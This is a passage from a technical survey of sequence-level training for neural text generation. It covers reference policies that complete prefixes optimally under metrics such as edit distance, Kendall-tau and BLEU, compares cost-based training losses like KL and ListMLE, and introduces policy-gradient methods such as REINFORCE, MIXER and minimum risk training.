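| Spelling, 50% noise | 41.9 | 37.1 | 36.6–37.1 | 38.1 | 37.1–38.0 |

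Sampling made training about five times faster with almost no loss in performance. With the loss that targets the lowest-cost token, even uniform random sampling did as well as using the full set of tokens, although it left out nearly 90% of the characters in the spelling task. This may be because the sample always includes the reference token, which probably has the lowest cost much of the time.

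For translation, Leblond and colleagues tried 25 tokens per position, which reduces the number of roll-outs for a 20-word sentence from 456,000 to 500. Most words in a large vocabulary are very unlikely to fit at a given position, so they took the 15 most probable ones and added 10 words from around the same position in the reference. Translation models often skip or repeat a word, and including the neighbouring reference words gives those mistakes a cost. Saparina and Osokin used the same selection for translation and code. For word ordering, they could try every word that the model had not yet placed.

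Another way to save roll-outs is to train a second network to predict their results. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) does this for large language models, using a version of AggreVaTe called AggreVaTeD. A "guide" policy replaces the reference policy. The prefixes come from a mixture of the model and the guide, and the guide completes them. A value network trains on the scores of these completions and estimates the reward still to come from any prefix. The program uses those estimates to calculate how much better or worse a token is than what the guide would do, and raises the probability of the better ones. The stated aim is a model at least as good as its guide. However, the roll-outs come from the guide alone, so the counterexample behind Theorem 2 also applies here. The program can undervalue a token that leads to a better score only if the model continues differently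 from the guide.

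## Completing a partial sequence optimally for each metric

The quality of the costs computed from reference roll-outs depends on how well the reference policy completes each prefix. From an empty prefix, the policy can get a perfect score by writing out the reference sequence. *Unsupervised Search-based Structured Prediction* (2009) accordingly describes the loss of SEARN's initial policy as typically zero. Good and bad reference policies differ in how they complete a prefix that already contains a mistake.

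In the earlier example, the model has written "I took long" and the reference is "I took a long walk". Here the metric is edit distance, the smallest number of words to insert, delete or replace. If the policy copies the rest of the reference by position, the candidates "long", "walk" and "a" lead to "I took long long walk", "I took long walk walk" and "I took long a walk". Their edit distances are 1, 2 and 2, so the model learns to write "long" again. But stopping after "walk" gives "I took long walk", and following "a" with "long walk" gives "I took long a long walk", both at distance 1. All three candidates should therefore score the same, and the difference between them comes entirely from the policy's poor completions.

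In dependency parsing, the policy that Chang and colleagues labelled suboptimal had long been the default, until other researchers worked out how to find the best parse still reachable from a partly wrong one.

A program can find an optimal completion with little computation for Hamming loss, Kendall-tau distance and edit distance. The papers on learning to search use heuristics for BLEU and METEOR.

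### Hamming loss and phrase F-scores

Hamming loss compares output and reference position by position, so the total loss is the number of errors in the prefix, the candidate token and the remainder. Copying the rest of the reference is optimal because it leaves no errors in the remainder, whatever the prefix contains. After subtracting the lowest loss among the candidates, the reference token has a loss of 0 and every other token has a loss of 1.

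A bad completion works as well as an optimal one here if it is the same for every candidate, because it adds the same number of errors to each and leaves the differences between them unchanged. Chang and colleagues point this out for part-of-speech tagging, where bad reference policies that ignore the earlier tags are equivalent to the optimal one.

Hamming loss suits tagging, where every input word gets one label. It is a poor fit for free text, because one missing word shifts all the words after it. If the reference is "I took a long walk", the output "I took long walk" has three errors out of five under Hamming loss, but its edit distance is only 1.

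An optimal policy can also be simple for a metric that does not split into one part per token. Daumé and colleagues trained models to mark phrases in a sentence and scored them with F1, which is twice the number of correct phrases divided by the total number of phrases in the output and the reference. Suppose "Great American" is a noun phrase and the model has labelled "Great" as the start of a verb phrase. It can no longer get this phrase right, but it can avoid starting another wrong one. The optimal policy therefore labels "American" as outside any phrase and resumes copying the reference labels when the next phrase begins. Extending the wrong verb phrase over "American" would score equally well. Daumé and colleagues broke such ties the same way every time to keep noise out of the training data.

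Some reference policies use no metric. Welleck, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Monotonic Sequential Text Generation*, trained a model to place a word anywhere in a sentence and then fill in the text to its left and right. Their reference policy accepts any word that still allows the model to produce the exact reference. They also used this policy for the roll-in, so the training prefixes never contained a mistake for it to repair.

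### The Kendall-tau distance

To prove that adding the missing tokens in reference order is optimal, Saparina and Osokin number the tokens 1 to n by their place in the reference. If the model has already placed k of them, the inverted pairs fall into three groups:

K × n(n − 1)/2 = (inversions within the prefix) + (inversions between prefix and remainder) + (inversions within the remainder)

The first number is fixed because the prefix is already there. The second is also fixed, because every prefix token comes before every missing token however the missing tokens are ordered, so a pair is inverted exactly when its prefix token is the higher-numbered one. Only the third number depends on the completion. It is zero if the missing tokens appear in increasing order and at least 1 otherwise, so increasing order is the only optimal completion.

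With six tokens and the prefix 4 2, for example, the missing tokens are 1, 3, 5 and 6. The pair 4–2 is inverted within the prefix, and the pairs 4–1, 4–3 and 2–1 are inverted between the prefix and the missing tokens. Completing the sequence as 4 2 1 3 5 6 leaves only these 4 of the 15 pairs inverted. Reversing the missing tokens, to give 4 2 6 5 3 1, inverts six more.

By the same argument, a program can count the inversions each candidate token adds without doing a roll-out. Choosing a token now puts it ahead of all the other missing tokens, so it adds one inversion for each of them that precedes it in the reference. After the prefix 4 2, the tokens 1, 3, 5 and 6 add 0, 1, 2 and 3 inversions, respectively. The program needs roll-outs only when the model itself is to complete the sequence.

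### Edit distance

Speech recognition systems are usually scored by edit distance, in characters or words. Sabour, Chan and Norouzi (2018), in *Optimal Completion Distillation for Sequence Learning*, showed how to find every optimal next token for every prefix of an output at once. They start from the standard table for computing edit distance. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i tokens of the output y and the first j tokens of the reference r. Then:

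D(i, j) = min { D(i − 1, j) + 1, D(i, j − 1) + 1, D(i − 1, j − 1) + [yᵢ ≠ rⱼ] }

The three options are to delete an output token, insert a reference token, or pair the two tokens, which adds 1 to the edit distance if they differ. In the table below for the output "I took long walk", each row adds one word to the output, and each column adds one word to the reference.

| Output up to | (nothing) | I | took | a | long | walk | Row minimum | Best next token |
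| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | I |
| I | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | took |
| took | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | a |
| long | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | a, long, walk |
| walk | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | (end) |

No completion can bring the final edit distance below the minimum of the prefix's row. Any way of editing the finished output into the reference turns the prefix into some first part of the reference, which takes at least as many edits as the row minimum, and editing the rest cannot lower that count. The minimum is achievable because copying the rest of the reference from a column where it occurs needs no further edits. The best next tokens are therefore the reference tokens that follow the columns with the minimum. Any other token raises the lowest achievable distance by exactly one.

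In the fourth row, the minimum occurs three times because there are three ways to interpret the mistake. The best next word is "a" if "long" is an extra word, "long" if it is a substitute for "a", and "walk" if it is the right word after a missing "a". The three resulting sentences have the same edit distance, although only "I took long walk" reads like a mistake a person might make.

In *Task Loss Estimation for Sequence Prediction*, Bahdanau, Serdyuk and colleagues (2015) had already used the loss of the best possible continuation, which they called the optimistic task loss. They trained a speech recogniser to predict how much each next token would change this loss, and reduced its character error rate by 13% compared with likelihood training. Sabour and colleagues instead trained their network to give equal probability to all the best next tokens and none to the rest. They sampled every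 training prefix from the network itself, without pretraining it.

The table keeps the computation small. For a 20-word output and a 20-word reference, it has 441 cells, whereas SEARNN would need hundreds of thousands of roll-outs to try every word at every position. Sabour and colleagues put the slowdown relative to MLE at 20% or less, most of it from generating the prefixes.

The method was tested on recordings of people reading the Wall Street Journal, using a model that outputs one character at a time. The table gives error rates in percent.

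| Training prefixes | Target at each position | Characters | Words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference (MLE) | Reference token at that position | 3.6 | 10.6 |
| Mixed, best schedule | Reference token at that position | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Model only | Reference token at that position | 12.1 | 35.6 |
| Model only | One optimal token, for the shortest output | 3.8 | 12.7 |
| Model only | One optimal token, for the closest word count | 3.3 | 10.2 |
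| Model only | All optimal tokens | 3.1 | 9.3 |

The third and last rows both use only the model's own prefixes. Replacing position-by-position targets with optimal ones cut the word error rate from 35.6% to 9.3%, which is strong evidence that the completion policy matters. The fourth row's targets are also optimal for edit distance, but breaking ties by always choosing the target that gives the shortest output made the model worse than MLE.

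On LibriSpeech, a larger collection of read audiobooks, optimal completion reduced the word error rate from 5.7% to 4.5% on the clean test set and from 15.4% to 13.3% on the harder one. In 2018 these were the best published results for end-to-end recognisers without a separate language model.

Leblond and colleagues thought SEARNN's trouble with learned roll-ins in translation might come from a weak reference policy. Sabour and colleagues' results fit that explanation. With exact targets, they could train on model prefixes from the first step, even though more than a quarter of the prefix tokens differed from the reference for most of the training. But their task was speech recognition, where a recording largely determines its transcript, while a sentence has many good translations, so their results don't settle whether the reference policy caused SEARNN's trouble.

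### BLEU

The table for edit distance works because one row contains everything about the prefix that matters later. BLEU has no such compact summary, because whether a later n-gram counts toward the score depends on how often the output already contains it, and the brevity penalty depends on the final length.

Leusch, Matusov and Ney (2008), in *Complexity of finding the BLEU-optimal hypothesis in a confusion network*, studied a related problem, finding the path with the best BLEU score through a network that lists alternative words for each position in a translation. This is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, but they give an efficient algorithm for BLEU-1, which uses only single words. *Computing Lattice BLEU Oracle Scores for Machine Translation* notes that the problem is also NP-hard for sentence-level approximations of BLEU. These proofs do not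 show that completing a prefix is equally hard, because the networks restrict which words can follow one another, while a roll-out can add any words. However, neither paper offers an efficient way to complete a prefix.

A constraint also made it intractable to find the best completion under ROUGE-2 in Daumé and colleagues' summariser, which could add a word only after adding the word above it in the parse tree.

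For translation, Leblond and colleagues found copying by position too crude. Their policy appends each suffix of the reference to the prefix and keeps the completion with the highest BLEU-1 score. For training, they still score the completed sentence with smoothed BLEU-4 and use BLEU-1 only to choose the completion.

They did not select the suffix with BLEU-4 because the best one then tended to be the entire reference, which made the costs uninformative. The example sentence has the same problem. These are the scores, without smoothing, after adding each suffix to "I took long":

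| Suffix added | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| walk | 78 | 0 |
| long walk | 80 | 0 |
| a long walk | 83 | 0 |
| took a long walk | 71 | 47 |
| I took a long walk | 63 | 52 |

BLEU-4 rewards long runs of words that match the reference, and the surest way to produce them after a mistake is to start again and write out the entire reference. Adding one to the counts of the longer n-grams, a common form of smoothing, removes zero counts, but the entire reference is still the highest-scoring completion.

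Suppose the program tries "walk" and "bicycle" as the next word. In both cases it appends the whole reference, which already contains every n-gram that can count toward the score. The trial word only adds length, so both sentences score 45, and the cost vector no longer distinguishes a sensible word from a random one.

BLEU-1 gives no bonus for long runs, so repeating the sentence only lowers the precision. But it ignores word order, and the highest-scoring completion can still be a bad one. After "I took long walk", adding a second "walk" scores higher (80) than stopping (78), because one extra word lowers the score less than the brevity penalty does.

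### METEOR

The BLEU policy cannot serve for word ordering, because a prefix plus a suffix of the reference is usually not a permutation of the input. Saparina and Osokin's policy for METEOR, like their Kendall-tau policy, keeps track of which reference tokens the output has already used. METEOR penalises each additional chunk, so the policy tries to extend the current run of matched words:

1. At the start of the sentence, it takes the first token of the reference.
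2. If the reference token after the current one is still unused, it takes that token and so continues the chunk.
3. Otherwise, it starts a new chunk with the first unused token in the reference.

If no word occurs twice and the output contains only reference words, this policy adds as few chunks as possible. The used words divide the missing ones into separate runs that can never join into one chunk. A completion can save at most one new chunk, by continuing the current one, as the second rule does. Saparina and Osokin do not prove that the policy is optimal for the full METEOR score, which also depends on precision, recall and inexact matches such as synonyms.

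### The same mistake under five policies

Isozaki and colleagues' example from the opening section shows how much the policies differ. The reference is "he was interested in world history because he read the book", and the model has begun with "because he read". The Kendall-tau and METEOR policies match the "he" in the prefix to the second "he" in the reference.

| Policy | Completion of "because he read" | Result |
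| --- | --- | --- |
| Hamming loss | in world history because he read the book | 3 wrong positions |
| Kendall-tau distance | he was interested in world history the book | 18 of 55 pairs inverted |
| Edit distance (one of two optimal choices) | was interested in world history because he read the book | 2 edits |
| BLEU heuristic | was interested in world history because he read the book | BLEU of 75 |
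| METEOR heuristic | the book he was interested in world history | 2 chunks |

The first three policies are optimal for their metrics, but none produces an acceptable sentence. The Kendall-tau policy puts six other words in the middle of "read the book" because finishing the clause first would raise the number of inverted pairs from 18 to 30. Costs computed from an exact completion reflect the metric's faults as well as its merits.

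The BLEU heuristic also misses some completions that score well on BLEU. The METEOR heuristic's sentence has a BLEU score of 81, but the BLEU heuristic never evaluates it because "the book he was interested in world history" is not a suffix of the reference. With "the" as the next word, the best suffix by BLEU-1 gives a sentence with a BLEU score of only 69, so the program assigns "the" a higher cost than "was", which leads to a score of 75.

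A heuristic completion thus puts a proxy into the training signal before any test metric is computed. SEARNN's translation experiment used BLEU-1 to choose the completions, smoothed sentence-level BLEU to score them, and corpus-level BLEU to evaluate the trained model. Half of the roll-outs used the model instead of the heuristic, which reduces the proxy's effect but makes the costs depend on the model's mistakes. Leblond and colleagues expected a better reference policy to improve performance. They did not report how far the heuristic's completions fell short of the best ones, so it is hard to say how much of the possible gain was lost by using the heuristic.

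### Optimal with hindsight

Even an exact policy is optimal only for the reference text it is given. Daumé and colleagues credit Tong Zhang with observing that this text may be noisy, in which case the policy is not optimal for the true distribution of outputs.

Suppose the first choice in a sentence is between a safe wording with a loss of 0.2 and a risky one. The risky wording requires a second choice between two words that translators use equally often, with a loss of 0 for matching the reference and 1 for missing it. The reference policy has access to the translator's word, so its roll-outs give the risky wording a loss of 0. The model has to choose without that information, so its loss would average 0.5. Training on reference roll-outs therefore leads the model to choose the risky wording. With an even mixture of reference and learned roll-outs, the risky wording has an average loss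 of 0.25, slightly more than the safe wording's 0.2, so the safe wording becomes the better choice.

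## From costs to a training loss

Once every candidate token has a cost, training needs a loss that turns the costs into a change in the network's scores. The simplest loss trains the model to pick the lowest-cost token and ignores how much worse the others are. Because this discards information that took many roll-outs to compute, researchers have also tried losses that use the whole cost vector, but the extra information has mattered less than one might expect.

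### Four losses for one cost vector

In the four-token example, the model has written 2, and the tokens 1, 3 and 4 have costs 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Token a has cost c(a), and the network gives it the score s(a). A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, p(a) = exp(s(a)) / ∑ exp(s(b)), where the sum is over every token b the program has tried.

Leblond and colleagues used two losses in SEARNN. Their log-loss is −log p(a\*), where a\* is the cheapest token. It is the MLE loss with a\* in place of the reference token. Their KL loss first converts the costs into a target distribution:

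P(a) = exp(−α c(a)) / ∑ exp(−α c(b))

Training then minimises the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from the target. Because the costs are fixed during the update, this is the same as minimising −∑ P(a) log p(a), where P is the target and p is the model's distribution. The scale parameter α, which some papers replace with its inverse, the temperature, controls how sharply the target favours low-cost tokens. Adding the same amount to every cost leaves the target unchanged, so subtracting the lowest cost first makes no difference to this loss.

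Saparina and Osokin added two losses that depend only on the order of the costs. One keeps the KL loss but assigns the target probabilities by rank. The token with the lowest cost gets q, the next q(1 − q), the next q(1 − q)², and so on, with the last token getting the remaining probability. The parameter q is between 0.5 and 1.

The other is top-k ListMLE, which Xia, Liu and Li (2009), in *Statistical Consistency of Top-k Ranking*, developed for search engines, where users mostly look at the first few results. If a₁, a₂, … are the tokens from cheapest to most expensive, the loss is:

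L = −∑ᵢ₌₁ᵏ log [ exp(s(aᵢ)) / ∑ⱼ≥ᵢ exp(s(aⱼ)) ]

The first term trains the model to score the lowest-cost token above all the others. The second leaves that token out and trains the model to score the token with the next-lowest cost above the rest. With k = 1, only the first term remains, and the loss is the log-loss on the lowest-cost token.

Suppose the model currently gives tokens 1, 3 and 4 probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The last column below gives the direction in which a gradient step moves their scores. For every loss with a target, that direction is the target minus the model's probability.

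| Loss | Target for tokens 1, 3, 4 | Push on their scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-loss on the cheapest token | 1, 0, 0 | +0.50, −0.20, −0.30 |
| KL, α = 1 | 0.39, 0.33, 0.28 | −0.11, +0.13, −0.02 |
| KL, α = 10 | 0.82, 0.15, 0.03 | +0.32, −0.05, −0.27 |
| KL, α = 100 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | +0.50, −0.20, −0.30 |
| KL by order, q = 0.9 | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | +0.40, −0.11, −0.29 |
| KL by order, q = 0.7 | 0.70, 0.21, 0.09 | +0.20, +0.01, −0.21 |
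| Top-2 ListMLE | none | +0.50, +0.40, −0.90 |

With α = 1, the KL loss update lowers the best token's score because the model already gives that token more probability than its target of 0.39. With α = 100, the KL loss becomes the log-loss. Top-2 ListMLE raises token 3's score almost as much as token 1's because one of its two terms concerns only second place.

### MLE and label smoothing as special cases

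Under Hamming loss with the reference policy in both roles, the log-loss reduces to MLE, and the KL loss reduces to MLE with label smoothing, which people commonly use to keep the model from becoming overconfident. Every wrong token has the same cost in this setting, so the KL loss's target gives the reference token most of the probability and divides the rest equally among the other tokens. For example, with 26 letters, a cost of 1 for a wrong letter and α = 5.4, the target gives the reference letter a probability of 0.90 and each of the others 0.004.

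Leblond and colleagues therefore describe SEARNN with the KL loss as learned label smoothing, in which the costs determine how the spare probability is distributed. In character recognition, the KL loss clearly beat the log-loss, but some of the gain may come from the smoothing rather than from the metric. Half of the roll-outs copied the reference, which under Hamming loss produces a plain label-smoothing target. They report no MLE run with label smoothing, which would separate the two effects. On spelling correction, where the costs come from edit distance, the KL loss had no consistent advantage.

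### The losses that failed in SEARNN

Leblond and colleagues also tried three losses that put the size of the costs to more direct use:

- The structured hinge loss, max(s(a) + c(a)) − s(a\*), wants each token's score to be lower than the cheapest token's by at least the difference in their costs. The models learned, but did slightly worse than with MLE.
- The cost-augmented softmax is the log-loss with αc(a) added to every score during training, which makes expensive tokens harder to beat. It brought no significant improvement over the log-loss, even after tuning α.
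- The consistent loss, ∑ c(a) log(1 + exp(s̃(a))), penalises high scores in proportion to cost, where s̃(a) is the score minus the average score. It was hard to optimise and gave no significant gain over MLE.

The cost-augmented softmax is the most informative failure because it differs so little from a loss that worked. In the example with α = 10, it pushes the three scores by +0.95, −0.11 and −0.84, so nearly all the downward push is on the token with the highest cost. The other two failed losses may have failed for reasons unrelated to the costs. Leblond and colleagues point out that decades of work on recurrent networks and their optimisers have had MLE in mind, which favours losses that resemble it.

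### Order against size

Saparina and Osokin compared the KL loss with the order-based losses on three tasks: putting the shuffled words of image captions back in order, writing Python code from English descriptions, and translating captions from German. They used the same kind of recurrent network and greedy decoding for all three, and trained on Kendall-tau costs for word ordering and BLEU costs for the other two.

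| Task and test metric | MLE | KL | KL by order, q = 0.9 | KL by order, q = 0.7 | Top-1 ListMLE | Top-2 ListMLE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word ordering, Kendall-tau distance (lower is better) | 15.20 | 14.30 | 14.03 | 14.05 | 14.15 | 14.14 |
| Code generation, BLEU (higher is better) | 51.46 | 60.69 | 58.90 | 59.40 | 59.42 | 40.41 |
| Translation, BLEU (higher is better) | 38.71 | 40.52 | 40.72 | 40.53 | 40.28 | 38.94 |

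Top-1 ListMLE uses only the identity of the lowest-cost token. It achieves at least 86% of the original KL loss's gain over MLE on code and translation, and exceeds that gain on word ordering.

The table supports the conclusion that losses using only the order of the costs do nearly as well as the original KL loss. Saparina and Osokin go further and conclude that these order-based losses do better on word ordering and translation. All of them do better on word ordering, but on translation the best of them leads by 0.2 BLEU points, q = 0.7 is level with the original, and both ListMLE versions are behind it. On code generation, the original loss is better by more than a point. The paper reports single figures with no spread over repeated runs, so most of these differences are too small to rely on.

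Top-2 ListMLE loses 11 BLEU points against MLE on code. A possible explanation comes from Xia and colleagues, who proved that a loss that depends on more positions in the ranking than necessary can put the wrong item first. In a numerical version of their counterexample, the model can't tell apart situations in which the tokens rank differently by cost. From lowest to highest cost, the order is A, B, C in 40% of these situations; B, A, C in 30%; and C, B, A in 30%. A has the lowest cost most often, so the log-loss gives it the highest probability. Top-2 ListMLE reaches its minimum at about 36% for A, 51% for B and 13% for C, so greedy decoding picks B.

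The runner-up may also be close to meaningless in code. Where only one token fits, small chance differences in the roll-outs decide which wrong token comes second, yet top-2 ListMLE gives that token a full loss term. With q = 0.9, the runner-up gets a target of only 0.09. In word ordering, the runner-up is usually a word that belongs slightly later in the sentence, and top-2 ListMLE did no harm there.

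### Why the scale has to be so large

Saparina and Osokin found that the original KL loss worked only with α between 100 and 1,000. Values from 1 to 10 gave worse models, and values above 1,000 brought no improvement. Leblond and colleagues had also chosen 200 for translation using validation data. At these values the target puts nearly all its probability on one or two tokens, so the model learns only about those tokens at each step. Saparina and Osokin conclude that computing the other tokens' costs is effectively useless, although it is the most computationally demanding part of training. They see a parallel with what Choshen and colleagues found for policy gradients in translation.

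In general, the program has to try the alternatives to find the token with the lowest cost. It doesn't need accurate costs for the other tokens, so a rough estimate or a small sample of tokens should be enough. SEARNN's results with 5 tokens per position are consistent with this.

Nor is 100 as extreme as it sounds. With reference roll-outs, consecutive candidates in word ordering differ by one inverted pair, which is 1/6 of the distance for four words but only 1/190 for twenty. The same α therefore gives very different targets. This is the probability that the target assigns to the best first word:

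| Words in the sentence | α = 10 | α = 100 | α = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.99 |

At α = 10, the model learns almost nothing from a twenty-word sentence about which word should come first. Because the costs are evenly spaced here, the target has the same shape as the order-based one, except that q changes with sentence length. The order-based loss keeps q fixed, which may fully explain its small advantage on this task.

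BLEU costs have the same problem because one token rarely changes a sentence's score by much. If the best of 25 tokens leads to a BLEU score 5 points higher than each of the others, it gets 6% of the target probability at α = 10 and 99.9% at α = 200.

This problem came up earlier with game-playing networks. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) trained new networks to copy ones that estimate the future score of each possible action in an Atari game. They compared three losses: log-loss on the best action, squared error on the estimated values, and KL divergence to a softmax of the values, which worked best at a temperature of 0.01 (α = 100). On Breakout, the copies reached 78% of the original network's score with log-loss, 34% with squared error and 95% with KL divergence. Rusu and colleagues explain that the choice of action often depends on tiny differences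 in value, to which squared error gives little weight.

The softmax target is the distribution that minimises the expected cost minus 1/α times the entropy, a measure of how spread out the choice is. At α = 200, the entropy term favours an even split between two tokens over certainty about one by about a third of a BLEU point, so the target gives up very little of the metric for variety.

Dai, Xie and Hovy (2018), in *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization*, derived the token targets that give whole outputs probabilities proportional to exp(reward/temperature). Under these targets, the value of a token depends on all its possible continuations, so a token with many good continuations is worth more than one with a single good continuation. As the temperature approaches zero, the value comes to depend only on the best continuation. A target built from optimal completions is therefore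 exactly right in theory only when it is sharp, and a soft one is an approximation.

### Ties and near-ties

If two tokens are equally good, the order-based target must still rank one above the other, and with q = 0.9 the higher-ranked token gets at least nine times as much probability. The KL loss treats them equally at any α. Sabour and colleagues take the temperature of the same softmax to zero, which splits the probability equally among the tokens tied for best. In their speech recogniser, these shared targets worked better than breaking ties in favour of a single token.

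*Loss Functions for Multiset Prediction* (Welleck, Yao and colleagues, 2017) studies a task in which the possible next choices are almost always tied, because the objects in a picture can be listed in any order. The researchers set the target without roll-outs, by giving equal probability to every object not yet listed. When they instead trained models to list objects in a fixed order, accuracy depended heavily on the order. On pictures of four handwritten digits, a model trained to list them in random order got the whole list right 92% of the time, compared with 53% for one trained to list them by size.

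Even a sharp KL loss depends somewhat on the size of the costs, because it treats near-ties differently from large gaps. At α = 100, two tokens whose costs differ by 0.001 get almost equal shares, while with a difference of 0.1 the worse token gets almost nothing. This could be why the KL loss stayed ahead on code generation, though nobody has tested this explanation.

### Evidence from whole outputs

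Researchers have repeated the comparison with whole outputs as the candidates, with mixed results. In *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) continued training a summariser on several of its own summaries per text, comparing each with the reference. A loss that only requires the better of two summaries to be more probable raised ROUGE by 4.27%. Requiring a gap in probability that scales with the difference in quality raised it by 3.63%, and maximising expected quality raised it by 3.47%.

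In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) objected that losses that use only the order of responses treat quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. They weighted each pair of responses by the difference in their labels and by the ranks the model currently gives them. On Reddit summaries, a reward model preferred the outputs to the reference 90.6% of the time, against 88.3% for ListMLE and 49.4% for a loss that fits the labels directly. Replacing the label differences with a constant made the results worse. However, the weighted loss also performed best on a dataset where people had only ranked the responses, so the size of the labels can't explain all of its advantage.

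Policy gradient methods depend on the size of the rewards in another way, because the rewards determine how large each update is. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that learning is slow when the generator's likely outputs receive nearly equal rewards, however accurately the reward model ranks them. A softmax with a large α avoids this by turning small differences in score into large differences in probability.

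### What a sharp target gives up

The size of the cost differences matters most when the model is uncertain. Suppose a model can't tell a group of cases apart. In 60% of them, token A costs 0 and token B costs 0.01, and in the other 40%, A costs 0.5 and B costs 0. B is the safer choice, with an average cost of 0.006 against 0.2 for A. At α = 10, the targets give A an average probability of 32%, so the model picks B. At α = 200, that average rises to 53%, so the model picks A despite its higher average cost. The guarantees for SEARN and LOLS are about the cost of the chosen tokens, and a model can rank the lowest-cost token first most of the time without keeping that cost low.

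A sharp target also magnifies mistakes in the costs. In the earlier "because he read" example, SEARNN's BLEU heuristic wrongly placed "the" 6 BLEU points below "was". With those costs, the target would give "the" about half the probability of "was" at α = 10, and less than a hundred-thousandth of it at α = 200.

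## Training on the scores of whole sampled sequences

Learning to search assigns a separate loss to every token it tries, which takes many roll-outs. The main alternative samples one or more complete outputs from the model, scores each as a whole, and changes the parameters to make the better ones more probable. Most reward-based training of large language models now works this way, although several groups have reintroduced parts of learning to search since 2023.

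### The policy gradient

Let r(y) be the score of an output y. The aim is again to raise the expected score of a sampled output:

J = ∑ p(y | x) r(y)

Only the probabilities depend on the parameters, and the derivative of p equals p times the derivative of log p, which gives:

∇J = ∑ r(y) ∇p(y | x) = ∑ p(y | x) r(y) ∇log p(y | x)

The last expression is again an average over the model's own outputs, so the program can sample one output y and use r(y) ∇log p(y | x) as an estimate of the gradient. Ronald Williams introduced this estimator in 1992 and called it REINFORCE.

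This is the MLE gradient with the sampled output in place of the reference, multiplied by the output's score r(y). Because log p(y | x) is a sum over tokens, every token in the output gets the same weight.

The estimate is right on average but very noisy. Suppose a model has two possible outputs, A with a score of 80 and B with a score of 60, each with probability 0.5. BLEU is never negative, so REINFORCE makes whichever output it samples more probable, and A's probability rises on average only because its higher score gives it a larger push. Subtracting a baseline b from the score removes much of the noise. The table shows the push on A's logit, the number that the softmax turns into A's probability.

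| | If it samples A | If it samples B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No baseline | +40 | −30 | +5 |
| Baseline of 70 | +5 | +5 | +5 |

The average stays the same for any baseline. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, give the short proof:

∑ p(y | x) b ∇log p(y | x) = b ∇ ∑ p(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always sum to 1, so the extra term vanishes. The baseline may depend on the input, the position or the parameters, but not on the sampled output. The methods below differ mainly in where they get the baseline.

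### MIXER

A baseline does not help if all the samples are equally bad. An untrained network picks each word almost at random from a vocabulary of about 10,000, so its samples hardly ever contain anything worth reinforcing. Ranzato and colleagues never got plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time. Sampling becomes useful after likelihood training, because a good model is then effectively choosing among only about 50 words at each position.

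The MIXER method starts from an MLE model and switches to the reward in stages. In the first stage, the model trains by MLE on all but the last two or three words of each sequence. It samples those last words itself, and REINFORCE trains it on them using the score of the resulting sequence. Each later stage moves the boundary back by another two or three words. With 15-word captions and steps of three, REINFORCE covers the whole caption by the fifth stage. In learning-to-search terms, this is a reference roll-in that gradually shrinks to nothing, followed by a learned roll-out. Mixing the two losses without this schedule also failed to get training started from random parameters.

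MIXER's baseline is a linear regression that predicts the final score from the network's hidden state at each position. The regression's error does not feed back into the network. Ranzato and colleagues thought the baseline needed improvement more than any other part, since poor predictions slow convergence. Even so, MIXER scored 1 to 3 points higher than MLE on each of their three tasks.

### Self-critical training and learned critics

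Rennie and colleagues replaced the regression with the score of the model's own greedy output ŷ. The weight on every token of a sampled caption y is then r(y) − r(ŷ), so training makes the caption more probable if it scores higher than the greedy one and less probable if it scores lower. This requires generating one extra caption per image, but it doesn't require a second model.

Rennie and colleagues also started from an MLE model, but they dropped MIXER's schedule after finding that it made little or no difference on captioning. With CIDEr as the reward, their model scored 1.4 CIDEr points higher than one trained with MIXER.

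They also tried a baseline that changes from word to word. For the word at position t, the program keeps the sampled words before it, completes the caption greedily from there, and subtracts that caption's score. This learned roll-out from a learned prefix gives each word its own credit. Another variant samples only a few more words after position t and then finishes greedily, so less of the reward depends on chance. Neither variant improved results significantly. Captions rarely run beyond 15 words, so finer credit may have had little effect on this task.

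Actor-critic methods, which researchers also applied to sequence prediction in 2016, train a second network for the same purpose. This critic estimates the value of each word, which is the expected score of the finished output if the current model continues from there. The generator, or actor, trains on these estimates, so there is no need to sample a completion for every word. Rennie and colleagues note the drawback that the two networks learn from each other's outputs, and training can become unstable.

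### Minimum risk training

Minimum risk training (MRT) came from older statistical translation systems, where it had been in use since 2003. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015) brought it to neural translation in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*. It minimises the expected loss, or risk, over many candidate translations of the same sentence. The loss is the negative of a smoothed sentence BLEU, so −1 is perfect. Shen and colleagues illustrate the idea with three candidates and four models that assign them different probabilities:

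| Candidate | Loss | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y₁ | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| y₂ | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| y₃ | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Risk | | −0.50 | −0.61 | −0.71 | −0.83 |

Model 1 ranks the candidates in reverse order. Model 2 still gives the second-best translation a higher probability than the best one, but its risk is lower than model 1's because it has moved probability away from y₂. Models 3 and 4 both rank the candidates correctly, and model 4 has the lower risk because it gives the best candidate a higher probability.

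In practice, the program samples up to 100 outputs, removes duplicates and adds the reference translation. More samples brought no significant improvement. It then rescales the probabilities within this set S:

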